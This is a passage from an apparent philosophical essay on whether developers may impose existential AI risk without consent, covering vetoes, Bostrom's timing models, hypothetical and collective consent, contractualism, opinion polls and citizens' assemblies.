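Even a veto limited in this way has an odd feature. Suppose everyone on Earth were asked about a particular project, and each person independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing. The probability of unanimous agreement would be:

(1 − 0.000001)<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−3474</sup>

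A universal veto over superintelligence would therefore be a permanent ban, and the result would be known without polling eight billion people. Yampolskiy would welcome a permanent ban, though his case for it rests on his argument about control. Aguirre would not, because he wants humanity to be able to build superintelligence one day, given strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion. The veto would also still apply if the danger fell to just above the threshold and the benefits became enormous. It looks most reasonable when the risk is very high, but in that case the danger is already a strong reason for a ban.

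The narrower claim survives part of Hansson's objection, because forbidding a few projects need not stop technological progress. Developers who reply that requiring consent would make all engineering impossible are relying on examples that are nothing like their own work. But the claim cannot justify letting one person's refusal always prevail over everyone else's agreement.

### What refusal would cost other people

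Refusing superintelligence also affects people who would have accepted it. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary ageing and disease. About 170,000 people die every day, a figure that Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) repeats in summarising his argument that the status quo is also unsafe. If a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a veto that delayed it by a year could result in tens of millions of preventable deaths.

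This argument depends mostly on the size of the benefit. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,400. Building it would raise average life expectancy at any risk of immediate extinction below about 97%, because 1 − 40/1,400 is 0.97. Bostrom's simplest model breaks even at about this level, though he denies that it shows such a risk is acceptable. With smaller benefits, people's interests diverge. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, someone with four years left would gain on average if the risk was below 83%, but a child with 75 years left would gain only if it was below 21%.

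Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist, and says that other important factors would affect the best timing. A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper objected that existing people also want their children to do well and the world not to end. In a reply to this paper and another by Amodei, Häggström called the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

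The surgery comparison also counts against proceeding without consent, since surgeons ask their patients for it. An 80-year-old may accept an operation that a 20-year-old declines, and the hospital can respect both decisions. A superintelligence would affect everyone at once, so any decision to proceed or stop would override the people who wanted the other.

These two ways of overriding people are not obviously equal. People normally have a much stronger claim against being killed than a claim that somebody develop a new medicine for them. Bostrom's defenders can reply that vetoing a willing developer is more than declining to help, just as blocking an ambulance is more than failing to call one. But a person is probably entitled to block an ambulance that is about to drive through her house. The harm done by a veto also depends on whether there is another way to find the cures. If Yampolskiy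 is right about narrow systems, a veto over superintelligence would sacrifice only the cures that those systems could not find, or would find later. If he is wrong, the veto would do far more harm, and the people who died waiting could fairly object that they had never authorised it.

### Overriding refusals in geoengineering

Häggström thinks the closest parallel to superintelligence in the literature on consent is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* quotes the Oxford Principles, a set of proposed rules for the field. Under these, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects "wherever possible", and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent, so consent is an aim rather than a strict condition.

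Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, defend a more specific exception. Critics of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, say it must not proceed without the consent of states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak answer that others can override a refusal by primary contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. On this view, a country that did much to heat the planet has a weaker right to forbid geoengineering.

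AI developers could not use this exception to dismiss most objections. The people who object to superintelligence did not cause cancer or old age. If a developer promised that its AI would solve climate change, the exception might apply to objectors in countries with high emissions. But the developer would still not have asked the innocent majority, including subsistence farmers, who emitted almost nothing and would face the same risk of extinction. Heavy polluters might lose the right to complain about higher fuel prices, but it is doubtful that they also lose their protection against a serious chance of being killed.

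The principle applies more clearly in the opposite direction, to the companies that build advanced AI and the governments that encourage them, because they are the main contributors to the danger. If contributing to a crisis weakens the right to refuse a remedy, a frontier developer has little standing to veto a safety inspection or a limit on training. A developer that says it must build a dangerous system before a reckless rival does would be in a similar position if its own work helped start the race.

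### Whether using AI counts as agreeing to its risks

More than a billion people use AI, and a developer might say that they have tacitly accepted its dangers by using it. John Locke argued similarly in 1689 that a person who merely travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, although he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

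Saner does not count the risks of a purchased product as imposed, because they arise from an agreement between buyer and seller. This helps the developer in the user case, since the terms of service may then cover a chatbot's wrong answers, at least if the company has been honest about them. But the user cannot accept risks on the farmer's behalf, and the farmer has signed no agreement.

For use to count as consent, people must also be able to refuse. Refusing must actually free them from the risk, and what they give up by refusing must be reasonable. It is reasonable for them to lose the service itself, since nobody is entitled to a company's product without its ordinary risks, but not to lose a job or a place at school.

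Nobody can buy their way out of a global catastrophe, at any price. Even a person who strongly opposes superintelligence has good reason to keep using AI to write her letters, because closing her account would not make her any safer. People who live downwind of a power station do not accept its fumes by switching on a lamp. Similarly, her use of AI shows that she finds it helpful, but not how much risk she is willing to run.

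Warning the public about AI risk does not amount to getting its consent. Developers could argue that it does, since their executives speak openly about extinction and people who carry on as before have therefore taken the risk knowingly. Saner argues against a similar claim about people who settle where they could have foreseen that a dangerous plant would later be built. If foreseeing a danger amounted to accepting it, he points out, anyone could announce hazardous plans and demand payment for dropping them. He also notes that new technologies usually arrive where people already live, and that calling these residents willing presumes "a deliberate choice that never took place". Everyone who was alive before the first frontier models is in the same position as those residents.

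### Children and people not yet born

More than two billion of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe are children, who cannot consent for themselves. A rule that requires the consent of each person at risk therefore could not be satisfied even if every adult in the world agreed. Anyone who defends the rule must either let adults decide for children or admit that it bans imposing the risk at all.

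Medical research rules let an adult volunteer for a dangerous experiment that will not benefit her, but they let parents enrol a child only if the risk is low or the child stands to benefit. A representative's permission therefore justifies less risk than a person's own consent. If the same holds for AI, the presence of children is a reason to set a lower limit on the danger for everyone, because developers cannot expose adults to it without also exposing children. Varelius's principle supports the same conclusion. Children have the most years to lose, so their interests should have at least as much weight as anyone's, but they cannot assert those interests themselves.

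Counting future people makes the expected loss from extinction far larger. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> more humans could live on this planet. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10 billion future lives, compared with 8,000 present ones. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but now considers it an impractical detour when AI threatens people who are already alive. It is also a detour for the argument from consent, because if humanity dies out, the people who would have been born never exist and so cannot complain that they were put at risk without being asked.

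Other future people could complain, because AI might do lasting damage without killing everyone. Yampolskiy warns of outcomes worse than extinction, in which people suffer so much that they wish they were dead. Anyone born into such a world would be a victim of decisions made before her birth. Requiring her actual consent would be absurd, because it would forbid every choice with lasting effects, including a choice to give up AI and the medicines it might have produced. But even if everyone alive today agreed to build superintelligence, they could consent only for themselves.

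## Hypothetical consent: what people would agree to

Nobody can ask people who are not yet born whether they accept the risks of AI, and nobody has asked most people alive now. A developer could still appeal to hypothetical consent by arguing that they would all accept those risks if they thought carefully about them. This argument depends heavily on who the imagined people are. If one theorist imagines well-informed people and another imagines people who do not know their own age or income, the two might reach different conclusions about what people would accept.

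### Permission and justification

Hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent. A surgeon operates on an unconscious accident victim on the assumption that the victim would agree, and most people think that is enough. But the surgeon may rely on this assumption only because the patient cannot answer and waiting could kill her. The assumption must also be about this particular patient. If she carries a card refusing blood transfusions, it doesn't matter that most patients would want one. An AI developer is in a different position because most of the people at risk are able to answer.

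In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the more general objection that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose the owner of a painting does not know on Monday that it is valuable, and would have accepted $100 for it. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. A buyer cannot demand the painting for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that the owner would have agreed on Monday, because the owner never promised to sell it.

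Hypothetical consent can also test whether an act can be justified to each person it affects. If a subsistence farmer would accept a risk after learning all the facts, she presumably has good reasons to accept it, and those reasons may justify the risk even if she has never heard of the developer. Dworkin's objection does not defeat this argument, because the argument does not depend on her having promised anything. He did point out that the imaginary agreement then adds nothing to the reasons. That seems mostly right, but the test is still useful because it requires reasons that are good enough for the farmer herself. It is not enough that other people gain more than she loses. A developer that passed the test could tell her that she has no good objection, but could not claim that she had agreed.

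### Three models of consent

*Consenting to Geoengineering* compares three models of consent: explicit (prior informed consent), implied (which other writers call tacit consent), and hypothetical. Wong also distinguishes using consent to make a decision politically legitimate from using it to justify a risk of harm to the individuals who bear it.

Explicit consent is the most direct way to make a decision legitimate, because people who have agreed to a decision can regard it as their own. But Wong thinks it is practically impossible to get explicit consent from everyone geoengineering would affect. Future generations cannot give it, and some methods would leave people no way to opt out. Hypothetical consent avoids these difficulties because it can cover people who do not exist yet, and a theorist can stipulate that the imagined people are informed and free.

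Wong complains that writers on geoengineering have mostly taken the explicit model of consent for granted, although it presupposes a particular ideal of political order that others may reasonably question. He does not conclude that hypothetical consent should replace it, and the same complaint applies to the hypothetical model. A government that relied on hypothetical consent would give a lot of power to whoever works out what people would agree to, and with AI that could easily be the developer. Hypothetical consent therefore looks like a weak source of legitimacy. It is better suited to justifying risks to individuals, a question that Wong mostly sets aside.

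### Choosing behind a veil

People who know their own circumstances often disagree about a risk because they stand to gain or lose different amounts. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls tried to remove this source of disagreement by imagining people choosing rules for society from behind a veil that hides who they are.

In the 1950s, Harsanyi described a chooser who has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. He argued that a rational person in this position would maximise expected welfare, and so choose the policy with the highest average welfare. For an AI release, the chooser would estimate how well each person's life would go if the release succeeded and if it failed, weight these estimates by the probability of each outcome, and average the results across everyone. Extinction would be a very large loss in this calculation, but a large enough benefit could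 outweigh it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also hides the probabilities from the choosers. They pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin, which protects whoever ends up worst off. Rawls had the basic institutions of a society in mind, and he thought the rule made sense only when the choosers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than they could be sure of anyway, and face other options that could turn out intolerably. Advanced AI fits the conditions about probabilities and intolerable outcomes fairly well, but the condition about gains does not fit a cancer patient who will die without a new treatment.

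Harsanyi replied in 1975 with an example in which a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago to get it. The plane might crash, so maximin requires taking the dull job, however safe flying is. Maximin would also forbid an AI model with a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of causing a disaster, if the disaster is worse than anything that could happen without the model. But the disaster may not be worse for the worst-off person, because without AI some child may die of a disease that AI would have cured. If the worst-off person is a child who dies young in either case, maximin ranks the two options equally, no matter how many children die in each.

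### Prospects before the risk and victims after it

A chooser who might turn out to be anyone can weigh one person's death against benefits to others. Contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is meant to prevent this. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint is compared separately with each other person's, so a million small benefits do not add up to outweigh one death.

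Contractualists disagree about when to assess complaints about a risk. On the ex ante view, a complaint depends on how a policy affects a person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Aaron James (2012) defended a version of this view, as did Frick (2015) in *Contractualism and social risk*. On the ex post view, a complaint depends on what eventually happens to the person.

Frick's vaccine example illustrates the difference between the ex ante and ex post views. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. On the ex ante view, the riskier vaccine is better, because each child has more reason to prefer a small risk of death to certain paralysis of a leg. On the ex post view, about 1,000 children will almost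 certainly die, and any one of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

The ex post view appears to forbid many ordinary activities, such as air travel and construction, because they are also bound to kill somebody. *The Luckless and the Doomed* considers how supporters of the ex post view could respond and defends it as a viable option. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the rival ex ante view has implications that most contractualists would find very hard to accept. For example, it would seem to allow doctors to cure a common disease by choosing a few people by lot and experimenting on them by force, since the scheme might improve everyone's prospects before the draw. Frick answers that each stage of a plan must be justifiable to each person at that stage, and nobody could justify the experiment to the people chosen.

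According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, another problem with the ex ante view is that it cannot explain why people who are eventually harmed by a useful but risky practice are owed compensation. If the practice gave them good prospects, they have already received what they were due under that view.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk rather than by the risk as people with limited knowledge see it. This would matter a lot for AI, because if a finished model already has a fatal flaw, the objective chance of disaster could be close to 100% even though its developer sincerely estimates 2%. The proposal accounts well for the idea that the victims were doomed from the start, but it cannot guide the decisions of a developer who does not know about the flaw.

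### A disaster that kills everyone or no one

Suppose a new AI model would certainly lead to a treatment that saves 1,000 people, though nobody can tell which 1,000. Like the model in Häggström's calculation, it also has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people.

On the ex ante view, developers should not release it, because the release would worsen everyone's prospects. Each person has a 1 in 8 million chance of being saved by the treatment and an eight times greater chance of dying because of the release.

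The ex post view can give the opposite answer. One version discounts a complaint by the probability that anyone will have it. If the developer withholds the model, 1,000 people will almost certainly die without the treatment, so their complaint keeps nearly its full strength. If the developer releases the model, there will almost certainly be no victims, so the complaint against release shrinks to a millionth of its strength. The ex post view, which was too strict about vaccines and air travel, is therefore the more permissive one here. Its supporters could refuse to discount complaints, but then the tiny chance that crossing a street leads to a global disaster would be enough to forbid crossing it.

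The ex ante verdict seems better in this case, because it is hard to justify a release that makes everyone more likely to die. But the ex ante view also has a problem. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could represent either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of humanity that dies. A policy certain to kill a random 97% of people and give the rest very long lives would offer each person the same prospects as a 97% chance of extinction. Most people would think the policy monstrous, however good the survivors' lives were. They may also think extinction is worse than the deaths of 97% of people, because it leaves nobody to carry on. Neither form of contractualism can easily account for that, since both consider each person's complaints separately.

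### No rule that everyone would accept

Hansson objects that hypothetical consent cannot settle which risks are acceptable, because there is no decision rule for risk that everyone would accept. Harsanyi and Rawls described very similar choices behind a veil of ignorance but derived conflicting rules from them. A theorist who claims to know what everyone would agree to has probably given the imagined people one attitude to risk, and has not shown that real people share it.

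The objection can be illustrated with some invented numbers. Suppose that AI will either add 20 years to every life or kill everyone immediately. A person who has *L* years left and wants to maximise expected years will accept a risk of death *x* if:

(1 − *x*)(*L* + 20) > *L*, or *x* < 20/(*L* + 20)

Now suppose that the value of a life is the square root of its remaining years, so that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − √(*L*/(*L* + 20)), which is much lower.

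| Years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk, maximising expected years | Highest acceptable risk, using the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 47% |
| 40 | 33% | 18% |
| 75 | 21% | 11% |

A person with 40 years left could reasonably maximise either their expected remaining years or the expected square root of those years. Bostrom suggests that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even with an extra $10,000 for winning. Someone who maximised expected years would be indifferent to the coin flip alone and would take it for any bonus they valued. Someone who used the square root would want their remaining years to quadruple before accepting a 50% risk of death.

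People would disagree even if everyone maximised expected years of life. In a society with equal numbers of people in each row of the table, AI that carried a 30% risk of death would raise average life expectancy from 41 years to 42.7, so Harsanyi's chooser would accept it. But the child's life expectancy would fall from 75 years to 66.5, so a child who knew her age and understood the odds would refuse. Ex ante contractualism might support accepting it too, because the people with 8 years left would gain 11.6 years on average, more than the child would lose. A contractualist who thinks a claim not to be killed is stronger than a claim to extra years would side with the child.

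Defenders of hypothetical consent can reply that they do not need one exact rule, because reasonable rules will often agree. In every column of the table, everyone would refuse a 90% risk and accept a 5% risk. But a 5% chance that everyone dies still sounds appalling, and the calculation leaves out most of the reasons why. It counts only the chooser's own years of life and gives no weight to their children or to the end of humanity.

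### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In February 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everybody could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. Häggström writes that Aaronson accepts this risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers, but Aaronson's definition weighs the risk against gaining knowledge, such as a quantum theory of gravity or an explanation of consciousness.

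Readers took the number for a forecast, so Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, gave a separate estimate of the danger. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2% as well. He thought the chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity was similar or perhaps higher, and concluded that research should proceed with extreme caution. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, joked that he had reached his estimate by taking the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends would consider sane (about 50%) and what his other friends would (about 0.1%):

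√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

The Faust parameter is hard to dispute as a statement of one person's preferences, but it is much less useful as hypothetical consent for anyone else. A theoretical computer scientist may care far more about quantum gravity than the farmer does, and the farmer might accept no risk at all for an answer to it. If a release required everyone's agreement, the person with the lowest Faust parameter would decide the matter. People with the same parameter could also disagree about a release because they might estimate its risk differently. Häggström's estimate, for example, is many times higher than Aaronson's.

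When critics ask what right OpenAI had to release its models to the public, Aaronson asks in return who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or cars. The comparison is fair for chatbots that sometimes make mistakes, but less persuasive for the systems he considers dangerous, since nobody thought the printing press had a 2% chance of ending humanity.

### Jones's planner

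In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies the trade-off between economic growth and extinction, asking under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. According to lecture notes from Markus Academy (2023), a planner in his simple model decides how many years to use AI. Each year increases consumption but also adds to the probability of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility people get from consumption.

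Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Another year of AI then offers a gain worth 10% of annual consumption against an expected loss worth 6%, so the planner continues. The planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, which happens eventually because richer people have more to lose and less use for extra money.

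How long the planner uses AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, even with the rest of the calculation unchanged. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them, the planner uses AI for 40 years, consumption rises about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. If doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Both assumptions are common in economics.

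Bostrom notes that the planner will tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because very rich people may have little use for a second house but still want to live longer.

*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for growth without AI and for safety research during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in his code, which had sometimes selected an option that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause was the best choice in some of the cases. The slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) list a paper by Jones on how much society should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI. People asked to consent to the risk would surely want to hear about this third option, besides continuing or stopping, before they answered.

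Jones's planner resembles Harsanyi's chooser, and the same objection applies. Average consumption can rise 55-fold without the farmer getting any of the increase, so the planner could approve a risk that she has good reason to refuse. The model is more useful for showing why people disagree about AI. Even if they agree on the danger, they can reach very different conclusions because they differ over how much extra wealth is worth to someone already rich.

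### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, with all of humanity as the patient. He estimates that people could gain from accepting a risk of up to 97%, assuming the only choices are to launch immediately or never launch. He also asks how long it would be worth waiting for safer technology.

In his simplest timing model, 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes each year, while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes 10% of what remains each year. Waiting the first year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to about 19%, another year would lower it by 1.9 points, but the loss would be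 about 2 points, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. Under this model, it is therefore best to launch after a little over nine years, with a risk of about 19% that everyone dies.

Later versions of Bostrom's model add risk aversion and a period of rapid safety progress once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it. In these versions, the best choice is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had already found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more. That makes sense, since an old person may not live to see a safer system, whereas humanity can usually wait.

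Bostrom agrees that people's interests conflict. Those who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour launching sooner. The result would change if years beyond about 70 added little to a life, because the young would then have much more to lose than the old had to gain. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

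Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent and pays too little attention to what people prefer. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, let alone a 20% or 95% risk. He cites no survey, but the guess is plausible. A defender of Bostrom's calculation could say that such people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he does oppose exposing everybody to a 95% risk of death for their own good.

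A commenter on the paper similarly objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can help inform it. This is a good defence of the calculation, but it also means that the calculation is advice to the people at risk, and a developer cannot treat it as their permission.

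The commenters also disputed how much people care about humanity's future, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out. One imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death, and predicted that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, although it would not shorten anyone's life. Another replied that people are having fewer children and doing little about climate change, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. People would have to be asked how much they care about humanity's future, because this would greatly affect how much risk they would accept.

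## Collective consent: what publics and governments can authorise

People would disagree about whether to accept the risks of AI, and groups that disagree usually vote. A vote can give collective consent, which binds even the members who lose. This is consent only in a loose sense, because the losers have not agreed to anything. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, calls group consent controversial, especially because its moral justification is unclear. A majority vote therefore cannot justify a developer's imposing risk in the way that each person's own agreement would, though it might give outvoted people a good reason to tolerate the result.

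### Why a majority might bind a minority

Part of the case for majority rule is that it gives everyone an equal say. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose view Rost summarises, holds that democratic institutions have authority because they treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. If a society has to choose one policy for everybody, some people will lose, but losing a vote in which each person counted once is not an insult. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always lets one changed vote break a tie.

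A fair procedure also gives people a chance to hear the evidence and change one another's minds before they vote. Expertise is no substitute for this deliberation. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that someone who knows more has a right to command.

Democracies can correct their mistakes as well. A party that loses one election can win the next, and a parliament can repeal a bad law. Similarly, in Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which Rost also discusses, people should follow an authority that helps them act on reasons they already have, but they need to be able to judge its record.

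An AI catastrophe would leave nobody to judge or correct the decision to risk it, even if the debate had been fair and everyone had had an equal say. The outvoted minority would never get another vote. A society that votes to wait can vote again the next year, although people who die of disease in the meantime will not get that second vote.

This asymmetry is a good reason to drop May's condition that a procedure should treat both options alike. A society can demand more support for the option it cannot undo. Sweden does something like this with its constitution, which parliament can normally amend only by passing the same change twice, with a general election in between. A vote on superintelligence could similarly require a two-thirds majority, repeated some years later. But just over a third of voters could then keep a cure from everyone else. That seems acceptable when the project carries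 a serious chance of killing those voters, and much less acceptable when the risk is tiny.

Another approach is to divide the decision into smaller steps that voters can still reverse, such as allowing a developer to train a model but not to release it. This helps only if the danger arises at a step that people can anticipate.

Some things are also beyond any majority's authority. Wong cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that even consent cannot normally justify slavery, and a majority vote can hardly justify more than consent does. A majority would plainly exceed its authority if it voted to kill a random 2% of the minority. It would have a better case for exposing everyone to a 2% risk of death, because its own members would run the same risk. But an elderly majority with much to gain from new medicines could still impose terms that suit it far better than they suit the young.

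### Being subject to someone else's decision

The participation principle holds that people whom a decision seriously affects should have a say in making it. Wong, who calls it the "all-affected principle", finds that it underlies the Oxford Principles for geoengineering. It is weaker than a consent requirement because it gives people a say but not a veto. It can also require involvement that consent does not, since a person can consent to a finished plan without having helped shape it. Hansson made this complaint about informed consent.

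Wong also distinguishes the legitimacy of an institution from the legitimacy of its decisions. A properly elected parliament can make a decision it had no right to make. Even a legitimate decision may not justify the risk to each individual, so winning a vote doesn't settle the question that Scanlon's and Hansson's theories address.

Republican political theorists explain why having no say is bad in itself. Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, even if it never does. Rost applies this to a future AI system that governs people, but it fits AI companies too. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A company spokesperson then said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards,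 according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A voluntary pause lowers the risk while it lasts but does little about domination, because the company can still choose to resume training.

Pettit's remedy is to give the people subject to a power an equal share of control over it and effective ways to contest its decisions. On this view, an outvoted citizen is in quite a different position from a subsistence farmer with no vote, although neither has agreed to anything. A sceptic could reply that one vote among 150 million almost never changes a result, so the citizen has hardly more control than the farmer. The usual answer is that voters hold control jointly, and that officials who have to face voters behave differently from those who do not. This answer is convincing for large groups, but less so for a small minority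 that always loses.

A developer that claims public permission should be able to say whether the body that gave permission includes the people exposed to the risk, whether its members knew what they were permitting, and whether their refusal would have stopped the project.

### What the polls asked

Opinion polls are the easiest evidence to find. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The share of US adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, and each pollster worded the question differently. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, since a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

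The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a view held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

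That question concerned the present pace of AI. At about the same time, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The word "companies" may have affected the answers, because a voter could object to private firms building superintelligence but worry less about a public laboratory doing so.

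The number of people who want AI development to stop depends even more on the wording. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a poll in October 2025. According to a comment on plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64% of respondents felt superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options for the pace of development in September 2026, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

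The two results can both be right, because "superhuman AI" sounds more alarming than "powerful AI", and people who want a slowdown will pick that option when a pollster offers it. Campaigners for a moratorium can still cite the 64% who wanted proof of safety first, while opponents can cite the 70% who did not choose to stop.

Quinnipiac's most useful question included a downside. It asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86% were in favour, with 9% against. But delay was the only downside it mentioned. None of these polls gave respondents experts' estimates of how likely a disaster was, or asked what chance of disaster they would accept for a cure for cancer. All of them left out children and the rest of the world, and their results don't bind developers.

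Strong opinions in a poll also do not mean that people will act on them. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters cared about.

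For all these reasons, a poll in which most people welcomed superintelligence would be poor authorisation for building it. Polls are much better evidence against a developer's claim that the public has already accepted the risk. People need only a basic awareness of AI to say that it is moving too fast, and most Americans say so.

### A petition that asks for public buy-in

The Future of Life Institute published its poll alongside the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the short petition whose signatures Rost counted. The petition calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". By June 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures, including those from a copy of the petition run by Ekō, a campaigning organisation.

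That is a large number for a petition, but about one person in 60,000 worldwide. The signatories chose themselves, so their number is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. They probably knew more about the issue than most poll respondents, since they had at least read the statement and made the effort to sign it, but they had no power to stop anything.

The statement's demand matters more here than its signatures. It requires public buy-in as well as scientific consensus. Under its terms, experts could not authorise superintelligence by themselves, even if they all thought it safe. It also makes the ban the default, so supporters would have to win over the public, rather than objectors having to organise resistance. This resembles the higher threshold for an irreversible choice.

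But the statement does not specify whose buy-in is necessary, how much of it counts as strong, or who would measure it. If a favourable opinion poll were enough, companies could choose the question's wording and advertise beforehand. Requiring nearly everyone to agree would come close to the individual veto. A referendum with a two-thirds threshold lies in between, and the statement's supporters might well disagree about whether it would be enough.

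### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies deal with ignorance better than polls or petitions do. Organisers select members by lot to resemble the wider population, and the members spend several days questioning experts and talking to one another before making recommendations.

Some panels have already considered AI. In November 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the British public during the government's AI Safety Summit. Their recommendations included a global AI governance body that would involve citizens as well as experts and governments. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, invited 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI over three weekends and advise on European policy. Neither panel could approve or forbid a model, and governments were free to ignore their advice.

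In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. The participants influenced how the model behaved, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build more powerful models. A company cannot fairly claim that people approved a project if it consulted them only about the details.

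An assembly of sixty people may be well informed and resemble the country, but its authority is open to question because other citizens did not choose its members or hear what they heard. Ireland dealt with this problem by holding a referendum after an assembly of 99 citizens had carefully examined the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. About two-thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. A country could decide on a frontier AI project in the same way, though a referendum campaign takes months and developers may release several models in that time.

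### Bills that would let a government refuse

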